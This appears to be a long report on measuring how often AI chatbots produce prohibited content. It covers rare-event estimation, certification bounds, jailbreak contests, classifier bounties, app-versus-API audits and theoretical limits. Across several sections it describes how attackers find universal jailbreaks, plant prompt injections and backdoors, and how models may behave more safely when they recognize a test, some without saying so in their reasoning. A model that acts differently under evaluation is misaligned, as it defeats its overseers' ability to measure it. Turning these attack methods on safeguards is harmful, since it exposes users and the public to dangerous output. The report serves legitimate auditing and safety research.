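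The longest forecasts in the paper covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method would work for billions of queries, since the trend line would only have to extend slightly further on a logarithmic plot. This is optimistic, because a new kind of failure has more chances to appear among so many additional queries, and checking the forecast would require running the billions of queries that the method is meant to avoid.

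Even rough forecasts can help an auditor decide how to spend a budget. In another experiment, the researchers forecast whether a cheap query-writing model or an expensive one would find the worse query for the same money. Their forecasts were correct 63 percent of the time, while always picking the model that won more often would have been correct 54 percent of the time. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79 percent of the time.

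### Importance sampling

The weakest part of the forecast is its use of one fixed sentence as a proxy for harm. A better measurement would cover every harmful answer to a query without waiting for the model to produce one by chance. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had studied a narrower version of this problem in 2024. They estimated how often prompts from an artificial source make a model produce one particular token, when the model always picks its most likely next token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead uses a method called importance sampling to estimate the total probability of all harmful answers to a fixed query.

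Suppose a model responds to a query with a recipe 1 time in 100,000. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has a 1 percent chance of seeing it. The auditor therefore makes a copy of the model with weakened refusals, which writes the same recipe half the time. The auditor then weights each recipe from the copy by the original's probability of writing that text divided by the copy's, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. If the copy writes the recipe in 490 of 1,000 answers, the estimated rate for the original model is 490 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 0.98 in 100,000.

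If only one recipe existed, the auditor could read its probability straight off the original model. Sampling is necessary because a model can word a recipe in countless ways and the auditor needs the total. The general formula for *k* answers from the copy is

*p* ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*y*) × *T*(*y*) / *C*(*y*)

where *T*(*y*) is the original (target) model's probability for the answer *y*, *C*(*y*) is the copy's, and *h*(*y*) is 1 if the grader considers the answer harmful and 0 if not.

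The formula is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off if the copy rarely writes a prohibited answer that makes up much of the original's total. Suppose the original also writes a second recipe 2 times in 100,000, which brings the true total to 3 in 100,000, but the copy writes it only once in 10,000. In 1,000 answers, the copy has a 90 percent chance of never writing the second recipe, in which case the auditor gets an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing. If the second recipe does appear once, it counts for 0.2 and raises the estimate to about 21 in 100,000.

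The copy therefore has to be harmful but otherwise close to the original. To make one, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction in which the two differ, and partly removed that direction while the model was running. They could also blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or have the original take over after the first few tokens of the answer. They used a search to pick the combination that gave the steadiest estimates.

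On the 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm them. Their accuracy depends on the copy having produced every important kind of harmful answer.

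The method also showed how much the wording of a request matters. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the target. The elicitation probability for a question about spreading xenophobia on Phi-4, another open-weight model, was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst paraphrase.

The researchers then used 30 percent of these paraphrases to forecast the worst probability in the remaining 70 percent, and the forecasts were close. This improves on the fixed sentence of Jones and colleagues, but it is a much easier test because the forecast covers only about twice as many queries as the measurement. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial systems seldom have.

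### Reaching rare events with queries alone

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events without access to the model's internals. Its method, RareTrap, starts with 1,000 random prompts and ranks the answers by severity. It keeps the prompts that produced the most severe tenth, varies them slightly to get 900 more, and rejects any variation whose answer falls below the severity cutoff for that tenth. It then repeats the process on the new set, and each round reaches events about ten times rarer than the last.

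The researchers used this method to measure how often models write extremely long answers, which waste computing power but aren't prohibited content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the cutoff rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243. In the last set, 23.3 percent of answers reached the 6,000-token target, giving an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 queries. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced fewer than one such answer on average.

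An auditor of prohibited content would struggle to copy this method. The search can rank results by length because length increases gradually, but it can't rank identical refusals, and neither can the automated searches described earlier. Eshra and colleagues also warn that ties can bias the estimate. The auditor would need a grader that reliably scores small steps from a flat refusal toward a full recipe. Safety filters add to the difficulty, since the provider's filter on Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73 percent of the starting prompts even though the researchers weren't asking for anything forbidden.

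The prompts are also unlike anything a person would type. RareTrap builds each one from 40 tokens chosen at random with the help of a second, usually small, language model. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their estimates can be used to compare models under identical conditions but don't show how often the behavior occurs in real use.

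### What certification methods bound

Some researchers go beyond estimates, using methods they call certification. These methods produce a bound on a probability and a mathematical argument that the true value can't lie beyond it, or is very unlikely to. Each certificate covers one precisely defined quantity, which may be much narrower than the overall safety of a system.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the chance that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, so the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a search finds a harmful opening whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, the model produces that opening 1 time in 10,000, and the answer counts as harmful whatever follows. The search adds up the probabilities of all the harmful branches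 it finds, and that sum is the lower bound.

The search uses the model's internal activity to decide where to look, much as the method for building an unsafe copy does. If this guidance is poor, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker but still correct. The bound needs no confidence level, unlike those from clean tests, because the probabilities come directly from the model and not from a sample.

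A search like this can prove that a violation is possible, but it can't prove that violations are impossible, because that claim covers every text and every prompt.

A proven lower bound can be too small to matter. Nazeri and colleagues proved that Phi-4, at a low randomness setting, has at least a 4 × 10^−34 chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about making an explosive. Ordinary sampling with the same small computing budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 26 percent. The lower bound shows that the model can produce such an answer, but a service that received this question a billion times a day might run for nearly 10^22 years before producing one. The lower bound for a question to Llama 3.2 about robbing a bank was about 1 in 750,000, which could matter to a popular service.

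The usefulness of a bound also depends on how accurately the grader identifies harmful answers. In most of these experiments, the grader counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. One answer about the explosive was counted as harmful even though it listed the explosive itself, under another name, as an ingredient.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) bounds an average over a whole family of prompts. An auditor describes the family in the Lumos programming language, and the program then draws independent random prompts from it. In one privacy test, the researchers put random mixtures of jailbreak instructions before ten text fragments that the model could complete with someone's email address. For each of 50 prompts per fragment, the tool BEAVER computed lower and upper bounds on the chance that the model would keep the address private. Lumos then combined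 these into bounds on the average for the family.

The resulting intervals were wide. Averaged over the ten fragments, the chance of revealing an address was, with 95 percent confidence, between 10 and 61 percent for a small Llama model and between 24 and 48 percent for a small Qwen model. When the researchers instead sampled one answer per prompt, the interval for both models was 1 to 6 percent. The results don't conflict, because sampling measures what a model does at its default settings, while BEAVER's bounds cover every answer the model could generate. But a developer and a critic could correctly quote very different numbers for the same model.

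Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical bounds over a named family are the strongest guarantees available for real systems. Older verification methods try to prove that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Chaudhary and colleagues say these methods don't scale to modern language models, lose too much precision and need access to the weights. Researchers have generally applied them to simple properties, such as whether a network's output stays the same when words in the input are replaced with others from a list.

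Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify a system that includes a guardrail model, a classifier that checks each statement as the main model completes it. If the guardrail flags a statement, the system generates it again. To certify the system, they run it on a set of prompts, average the guardrail's risk scores, and compute an upper bound on the average risk for further prompts from the same source. If every score is zero, their formula reduces to the rule of three.

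The guardrail both filters and grades the answers, so the certificate covers only violations the guardrail can recognize. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the basic version of their system never releases an answer that the guardrail rejects, but this doesn't rule out violations that the guardrail misses. Their experiments also used a loose limit, certifying settings that kept the average risk below 10 percent on prompts that included optimized jailbreaks. If the guardrail's scores were accurate, a system at that limit would produce about 100,000 violations in response to a million such prompts.

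Domain certification, which Emde and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the chance that a system releases a given text, whatever the prompt. It suits a system with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for tax questions. The developer trains a second model, the guide, only on text about taxes, and the guide does not receive the user's prompt. The system releases an answer only if the main model's probability for that text is at most *c* times the guide's. The chance that one attempt releases a text *y* is therefore at most *c* × *G*(*y*), where *G*(*y*) is the guide's probability for *y*. If the guide gives a particular nerve agent recipe a probability of 10^−80 and *c* is 10^30, no jailbreak can raise the chance of releasing that text above 10^−50 per attempt.

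Of these methods, domain certification comes closest to supporting the impossibility claim, but it bounds the probability of only one text at a time. If the recipe has 10^60 possible wordings and each has a bound of 10^−50, the bounds add up to 10^10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The approach is also harder to apply to a general chatbot. A system that has to answer chemistry questions needs a guide trained on chemistry, and that guide would give the recipe a much higher probability than one trained only on tax text.

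## Why a determined attacker can succeed where the test did not

Most of the bounds and forecasts described so far assume that queries come from a fixed source. Attackers adapt their queries and need only one success, so an average over millions of queries doesn't measure their chances.

An attacker who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed than one who tries once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of an attacker's *n* attempts. The card also reports a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the 8.5 percent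 figure would mean about 0.6 percent per attempt, and a report that listed only single attempts would make the model look 99.4 percent safe. Yet the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 45 percent. The true figure for 100 attempts is probably lower, because some of the tested behaviors are much harder to trigger than others.

### One query in a trillion, found in 40 steps

An attacker who learns from the answers can do far better than one who just keeps trying. For example, a system might give a nerve agent recipe only if 40 features of the query, such as its length and tone, are all set correctly. If each feature has two possible settings, only one of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) combinations works. Five million random queries have a 1 in 220,000 chance of including that combination, so an audit of that size would almost certainly miss it.

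Now suppose the refusal becomes slightly less firm each time the attacker switches a feature to the right setting, and firmer with each wrong switch. The attacker can start with any query and go through the features one at a time, switching each one and undoing the change if it didn't help. After at most 40 changes, every setting is right and the model gives the recipe.

The number of queries depends on how much the answers reveal.

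| What the answers reveal | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Whether each change helped, reliably | 41 |
| Whether each change helped, but correctly only three times in four | about 1,400 |
| Whether each change helped, for 20 of the 40 features | up to 1 million |
| Nothing until the recipe appears | up to 1.1 trillion |

With unreliable signals, the attacker can test each change 35 times and follow the majority, which gets all 40 features right 97 percent of the time. With signals for only 20 features, the attacker has to search about a million combinations of the other 20. At half a cent per query, a million queries cost about $5,000 and 1.1 trillion cost $5.5 billion. The violation rate is the same in every row, so a random audit can't distinguish these systems.

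Developers can make the search harder by giving the same short refusal to every query they refuse and by banning suspicious accounts. If each account were banned after ten queries, an attacker with reliable signals would need five accounts, while one with signals for only half the features might need 100,000.

Real weaknesses are more complicated than this example. Features interact, so a change that seems to help can lead to a dead end. But usually more than one combination works, and attackers already know what has worked on other systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asking an AI system how to make a lethal mixture. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts and eventually got a step-by-step recipe. An auditor can run the same kind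 of search, but a failed search counts as one campaign, no matter how many queries it used.

### A month of attacks on AI agents

The 2025 contest with 1.8 million attempts, mentioned earlier, shows that an average can be far from what attackers achieve. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes between March 8 and April 6. They targeted 22 models from eight developers without knowing which model they were attacking. Each model ran as an agent with simulated tools in one of 44 scenarios, and participants tried to make it leak confidential data, adopt harmful goals, take forbidden actions or produce prohibited content such as malicious code. Software graded the attempts, and experts from the British and American AI institutes could rule on appeals.

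Over 62,000 attempts, about 3.4 percent, succeeded. The success rate was 12.7 percent when counted by session. For prohibited content, it was 4.8 percent when participants wrote to the agent directly and 15.9 percent when they planted instructions in material that the agent read. Yet participants repeatedly got every model to carry out every type of behavior they targeted.

The researchers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The models failed on 20 to 60 percent of behaviors when given one attack per behavior, and most failed on nearly all when given ten. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures are too high for someone starting from nothing, but they are more realistic for an attacker who has a collection of other people's successful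 attacks. A single template, with only the harmful task changed, worked on 58 percent of behaviors for one older Google model.

The models in this contest are now well out of date, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the best current agents are much harder to attack. But many attackers can still succeed even when few attempts do. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, only 2.8 percent of attempts succeeded, but more than a thousand people broke a model.

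### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Two trials at Anthropic produced opposite results after similar amounts of work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier one, a bounty program for outsiders. Anthropic had added two classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one to check inputs and one to check outputs. It gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten.

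About 183 people actively participated. Anthropic's central estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though it usually says "more than 3,000 hours". None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. One report seemed to, but only because a programming error let the system keep sending text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed that error.

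Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. Someone with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6 percent of the time. In practice the steps may not be independent, since a method that works for one question often works for the next. An attacker can also retry the questions that fail.

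The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and opened a public demonstration on February 3, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that the company later updated, participants faced eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, so if Anthropic had closed the demonstration then, it would have missed the four people who did so over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

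Chance could explain why the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty program did not. One success among 339 people is a rate of 0.3 percent per person. If the 183 bounty participants had been equally likely to succeed, all of them would have failed 58 percent of the time. By the rule of three, their failure shows only that fewer than about 1.6 percent of similar people would succeed. Differences between the two tests could also explain the result. The demonstration probably used the later, looser filter, although Anthropic's post doesn't say so outright, and a filter that refuses nearly half of all traffic can block attacks more easily. Participants in the demonstration also got quick verdicts from an automated grader, while most bounty participants could resubmit a report only once after feedback.

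In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later setups with further bounties. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Classifier design | Queries | High-risk attacks | Queries per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
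| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| A cheap check of the model's internal activity that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last design refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours. This looks like progress, but the counts are small. Even if the last design were no better than the separate classifiers, the chance of finding at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries would be about 12 percent.

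The result for the third design shows that a test's outcome can depend on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the older system answer requests about biological misuse. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new method. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

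Improvement on one topic is little evidence of improvement on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, the leader of the institute's attack team said that a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse took about ten minutes on other requests. Across providers, the time needed to break a model ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break either. In data from the 2025 agent contest, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

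The most recent exact figure is six hours, the time the institute's team took in spring 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The shorter time doesn't show that safeguards weakened after the seven-hour result, because the two results cover different topics.

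According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6. It found some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's failure to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

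An outsider would usually need longer than these experts. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguards to study, a version of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also turned off some defenses so that the testers could attack others separately. These times don't apply to open-weight models, whose users can switch off filters and cheaply train the model not to refuse. Auditors also use this kind of training as a stress test.

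### What theory rules out

Some researchers have tried to prove that safeguards must fail, whatever developers do. Each proof depends on premises that real systems may not meet.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves that if a model has any chance of showing some behavior, there are prompts that trigger it, and longer prompts can trigger it more reliably. The proof treats the model as a blend of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part that write distinguishable text. A prompt in the style of the bad part makes the model more likely to continue in that style. Suppose the odds of the bad part start at one in a million, and the bad part is twice as likely as the good part to write each sentence of the prompt. The odds are then about even after 20 sentences and about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the bad part after 30.

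The theorem undermines any claim that a model is safe against every prompt just because training has made bad behavior rare. It doesn't show that anyone can find a prompt that triggers the behavior, or that such a prompt would fit within the system's length limit. It also covers only the model, so a separate filter might still block the prompt or the answer. And a real model may not divide into the two parts the theorem assumes.

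Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can correctly judge every output by its meaning, because the problem can be undecidable, which means that no program solves it in all cases. Judging computer code is one example, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and many other questions about what a program will do are also undecidable. A model that follows instructions well can also write an answer in a form that the filter cannot interpret. They add that permitted answers can combine into a forbidden one, a problem that Glukhov and others later measured in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*.

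A problem can be undecidable in general and still be easy in nearly every case that comes up. A filter can also avoid the difficulty by blocking whatever it can't interpret. That would stop some harmless code and foreign-language text, so a developer has to decide how much usefulness to give up. The proof would not apply to a filter that judged only the form of an answer, for instance by allowing only answers on an approved list, but a chatbot restricted this way would not be very useful.

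Ball and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that some puzzles can't be solved without a certain amount of computing, filtering prompts or answers can be computationally infeasible. Roughly, if a filter has much less computing power than the model, there can be requests that the model can decode and the filter can't. The theorem doesn't show that today's models obey such requests or that attackers use them. It also assumes that the filter has only black-box access to the model, but the last design in Cunningham and colleagues' table reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. Whether this is enough to catch such requests is an open question.

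Query audits face their hardest problem when the developer is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how someone training a classifier can add a backdoor that activates only for inputs with a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries reveals the backdoor. This resembles the 40-feature example, but with hundreds of features and no signals. If the backdoor required one particular 256-bit code, five million random guesses would have about a 4 in 10^71 chance of hitting it.

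An attacker without the key is no better able to find the backdoor than the auditor, so the theorem doesn't undermine a claim about ordinary attackers. It matters when the auditor can't trust the developer, or when someone else may have tampered with the training. The proof applies to classifiers and would need to be extended to cover chatbots. In a stronger version, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and training data, but only for certain training algorithms.

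### Cost as a measure of security

None of these theorems measures how much effort an attack takes, which is how people normally judge security. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools, and a safe can be useful even if a thief could open it in a week. By this standard, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours is an important improvement. It would deter casual misuse and give a developer more time to notice an attack. Anthropic points out that it left the classifiers unchanged during its demonstration, whereas a real service could update them and investigate users who repeatedly set them off. The participants also had a grader to show them when an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the answers in a laboratory.

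Repeated attack campaigns let an auditor estimate how likely attackers are to succeed, and they provide much better evidence of this than five million random queries do. If an auditor hires 60 independent teams for 40 hours each and all of them fail, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that a similar team has at most about a 5 percent chance of success. This takes 2,400 hours in total, well under the 3,700 spent on Anthropic's demonstration.

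However, it covers only one team. If 100 teams each had a 5 percent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. To show that the chance of any of the 100 succeeding is at most 5 percent, the auditor would need about 6,000 failed campaigns, or 240,000 hours of work. These calculations also assume that the teams are independent, but people who read the same forums tend to try the same ideas.

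Once attackers share a method, the difficulty of discovering it no longer protects anyone. In the UK institute's ten-minute result, the expert only had to look up a weakness that someone else had published. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports spending $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain it tested, and says that anyone could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. Publication also helps defenders, because developers can patch weaknesses they know about. This gives serious attackers a reason to keep their best methods secret, so auditors won't find them either.

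Measurements in expert hours go out of date as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools kept halving the cost of an hour's worth of expert work, five or six halvings would cancel the fortyfold gain the institute measured between its two systems. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. But for some models, adding real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, and FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety."

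Defenders can automate too, and the richest can outspend most attackers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of Nvidia A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 per hour, the search cost about $1 million, or 75 times FAR.AI's threshold. OpenAI also says it will continue the search while people use the model. This is a better answer to improving attackers than any single test before release, because the findings of a single test become outdated as attack tools improve.

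## Whether the public gets the system that was tested

Audit results also become outdated because systems change. Some never applied to the public's system at all, because the auditor and the public were using different versions. This can happen in several ways:

- The developer replaces the model or adjusts its filters without announcing it or changing the product's name.
- The app has filters or standing instructions that are missing from the API, the interface through which other programs use the model.
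- The company applies different settings in different countries, or to users it believes are under 18.
- A business that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, which may weaken the refusals.
- A setting such as the amount of randomness differs, which changes the chance of each answer.
- Someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it without filters.

### App and API

Auditors usually prefer the API because it is easy to automate, but most people use an app or website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. To make the API behave like the app, the researchers added publicly circulated copies of the apps' standing instructions,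 but the average gap, regardless of which scored higher, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. They also changed the randomness settings, which had no significant effect on accuracy.

These questions tested knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery. The gap could be larger for prohibited content, since filters are meant to block it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites evidence that the apps for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated sensitive prompts more strongly than their APIs did.

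An API test can overstate or understate harmful behavior in the app, so it can't be assumed to give a cautious estimate. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user drifted into delusions or conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, weighted by severity, through the API as through the app. ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app.

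### An audit of four chatbots

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested both routes with prohibited content. Their technical brief, from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy and its Media Ecosystem Observatory, covers six of the seven kinds of harm named in a Canadian online safety bill, leaving out sexual images of children for legal reasons.

An open-weight model played the attacker. It began each conversation with a harmless topic and moved toward one of ten forbidden goals over at most 20 turns, in English or French. A second model gave each answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how convincing it was and one for how specific. A run succeeded if an answer was not a refusal and its ratings added up to at least 8. Each system faced 60 runs, and 145 of the 420 succeeded.

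| Product | Success rate through the API | Success rate through the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude (Haiku 4.5) | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

The difference between 2 and 62 percent is far too large to be chance, although Claude's result comes from a single success, so its true rate could be as high as about 8 percent. Meta AI's low figure needs more caution because its classifier blocked 87 percent of runs, mostly in response to harmless opening messages. Many attacks therefore ended before they had properly begun, and an attacker who opened differently might do better.

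The tests of ChatGPT's app and its API reached different models. The API served GPT-5.3-chat, while the researchers' free account in the app received the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93 percent of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 the rest. The model sometimes changed in the middle of a conversation. The app appeared much safer than the API, but the 24-point gap could come from the app's safeguards, the different models or both. To separate these effects, an auditor would have to test the same model with and without the app. The researchers also reached the APIs through a broker, which may have introduced other differences.

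This problem matters to a regulator who wants to know whether OpenAI's filters work. For someone who only wants to know how often these attacks succeed on a free ChatGPT account, 38 percent is the relevant figure, whatever the cause.

### The same name, a different system

During the audit, Google released a new version of the Gemini model, and Steel and colleagues repeated all their API tests. The overall success rate of the attacks rose only from 58 to 62 percent, but the results for particular harms moved in opposite directions. Attacks seeking self-harm content succeeded in 10 of 12 runs on the old version and 4 of 12 on the new one, while successes for cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as the one for cyberbullying would be less than 2 percent likely, but finding one such difference among six categories is less surprising. Even so,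 an auditor who checked only the overall rate after the update would have missed these changes.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared results from August and October 2025 for OpenAI's API model "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior, such as suggesting outside help. In October, the proportions were roughly reversed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same through its API and website. In a later test, the API version still scored 75, while the website's answers often scored zero.

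### When the provider recognizes the auditor

The differences so far could all be accidental, but the company that runs the system could also give auditors a safer version on purpose. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had done something similar by programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI company could recognize an auditor by the account, the network address or the large number of similar queries.

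In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues analyze a provider that answers an audit truthfully and then switches models. The new model must give the same answers to the audited queries, because the auditor might repeat those queries, but it can answer all others differently. The auditor tries to choose queries that leave the provider as little freedom as possible to change the other answers.

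The proof concerns a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and the difference between two groups' approval rates. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so it can change by at most 2. If the provider's model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the difference can still change after the audit by as much as

2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor queried. The formula depends on how many inputs the auditor covered in each group, and it makes no difference which ones. A sophisticated audit that adapts to the answers therefore gives no more protection than a random sample of the same size and mix. If the auditor queries 1 percent of each group's inputs, the provider keeps 1.98 of the original 2 points of freedom.

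Real models can't produce every possible pattern of answers, so Godinot and colleagues also consider models that can fit any answers to a limited number of queries while staying accurate elsewhere. They prove a lower limit on the provider's freedom with such models, which again depends only on how many inputs the auditor covered. In their experiments on three datasets, more flexible kinds of model gave the provider more freedom.

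The theorem doesn't cover chatbots, but its reasoning applies to them. A dishonest provider could store five million audited queries with safe answers and use a different model for everything else. If it recognized the queries as they arrived, it could do this during the audit too. The auditor won't detect this by repeating old queries, but will by drawing new ones at random from the same source, as long as the provider can't tell them from other people's.

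### When the model recognizes the test

Even if the provider is honest, the model may behave differently when a query looks like a test. Researchers can look for signs of this in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. According to the review *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15 percent of behavioral audits, up from 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. The rate depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its experiments, but treats that as a lower bound because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The review cites Claude Mythos as a model that behaved as if it recognized tests but showed no sign of this in its reasoning.

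Researchers disagree about how much this affects safety results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which mentioning a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more of the FORTRESS prompts, and another in which the effects were limited in several open-weight models. The kind of test a model thinks it faces also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was more likely to comply with a harmful request when its reasoning described the request as a test of ability rather than safety. A clean result could therefore make a system look safer than it is, but nobody can yet say by how much for a given model.

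Suppose a model recognizes 99 percent of an auditor's five million queries as tests and never produces a violation in response to those. Only the other 50,000 queries provide evidence about how it responds when it does not detect a test. If those also produce no violations, the upper confidence bound on the violation rate for such queries is 6 in 100,000 instead of 6 in 10 million. If it recognizes all five million, the audit provides no bound for queries the model does not recognize as tests.

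However, a model responds only to its input, so if a real attacker sends the same text in the same setting, the model is just as likely to treat it as a test and refuse. Test recognition distorts an audit only when the auditor's queries contain clues that real ones lack, such as the typical wording of a benchmark. Auditors can reduce the problem by basing their queries on real conversations. They can also remove such clues from some queries and check whether violations become more common.

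### Ordinary accounts and fixed versions

Testing unannounced from ordinary accounts, as GAO did, makes it harder for a provider to treat the auditor differently. Wang and colleagues show how to run such tests through the app. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and other personalization, and started a fresh chat for every question. They also sent each question to the app and the API within seconds so that an update couldn't affect only one. An auditor could use the same design to compare an announced account with an unannounced one. If the announced account gets noticeably safer answers, its results don't reflect what the public gets.

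The main drawback is speed. To avoid overloading the services and triggering bot detection, the Stanford team sent at most 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, one account would need more than 11 years to send five million queries. One hundred accounts would need six weeks, but Steel and colleagues report that phone checks and device tracking make creating many accounts impractical. The provider may also ban accounts for sending so many harmful requests. A few accounts also can't represent all users, because ChatGPT applies restricted settings when its age-prediction model flags a user as possibly under 18.

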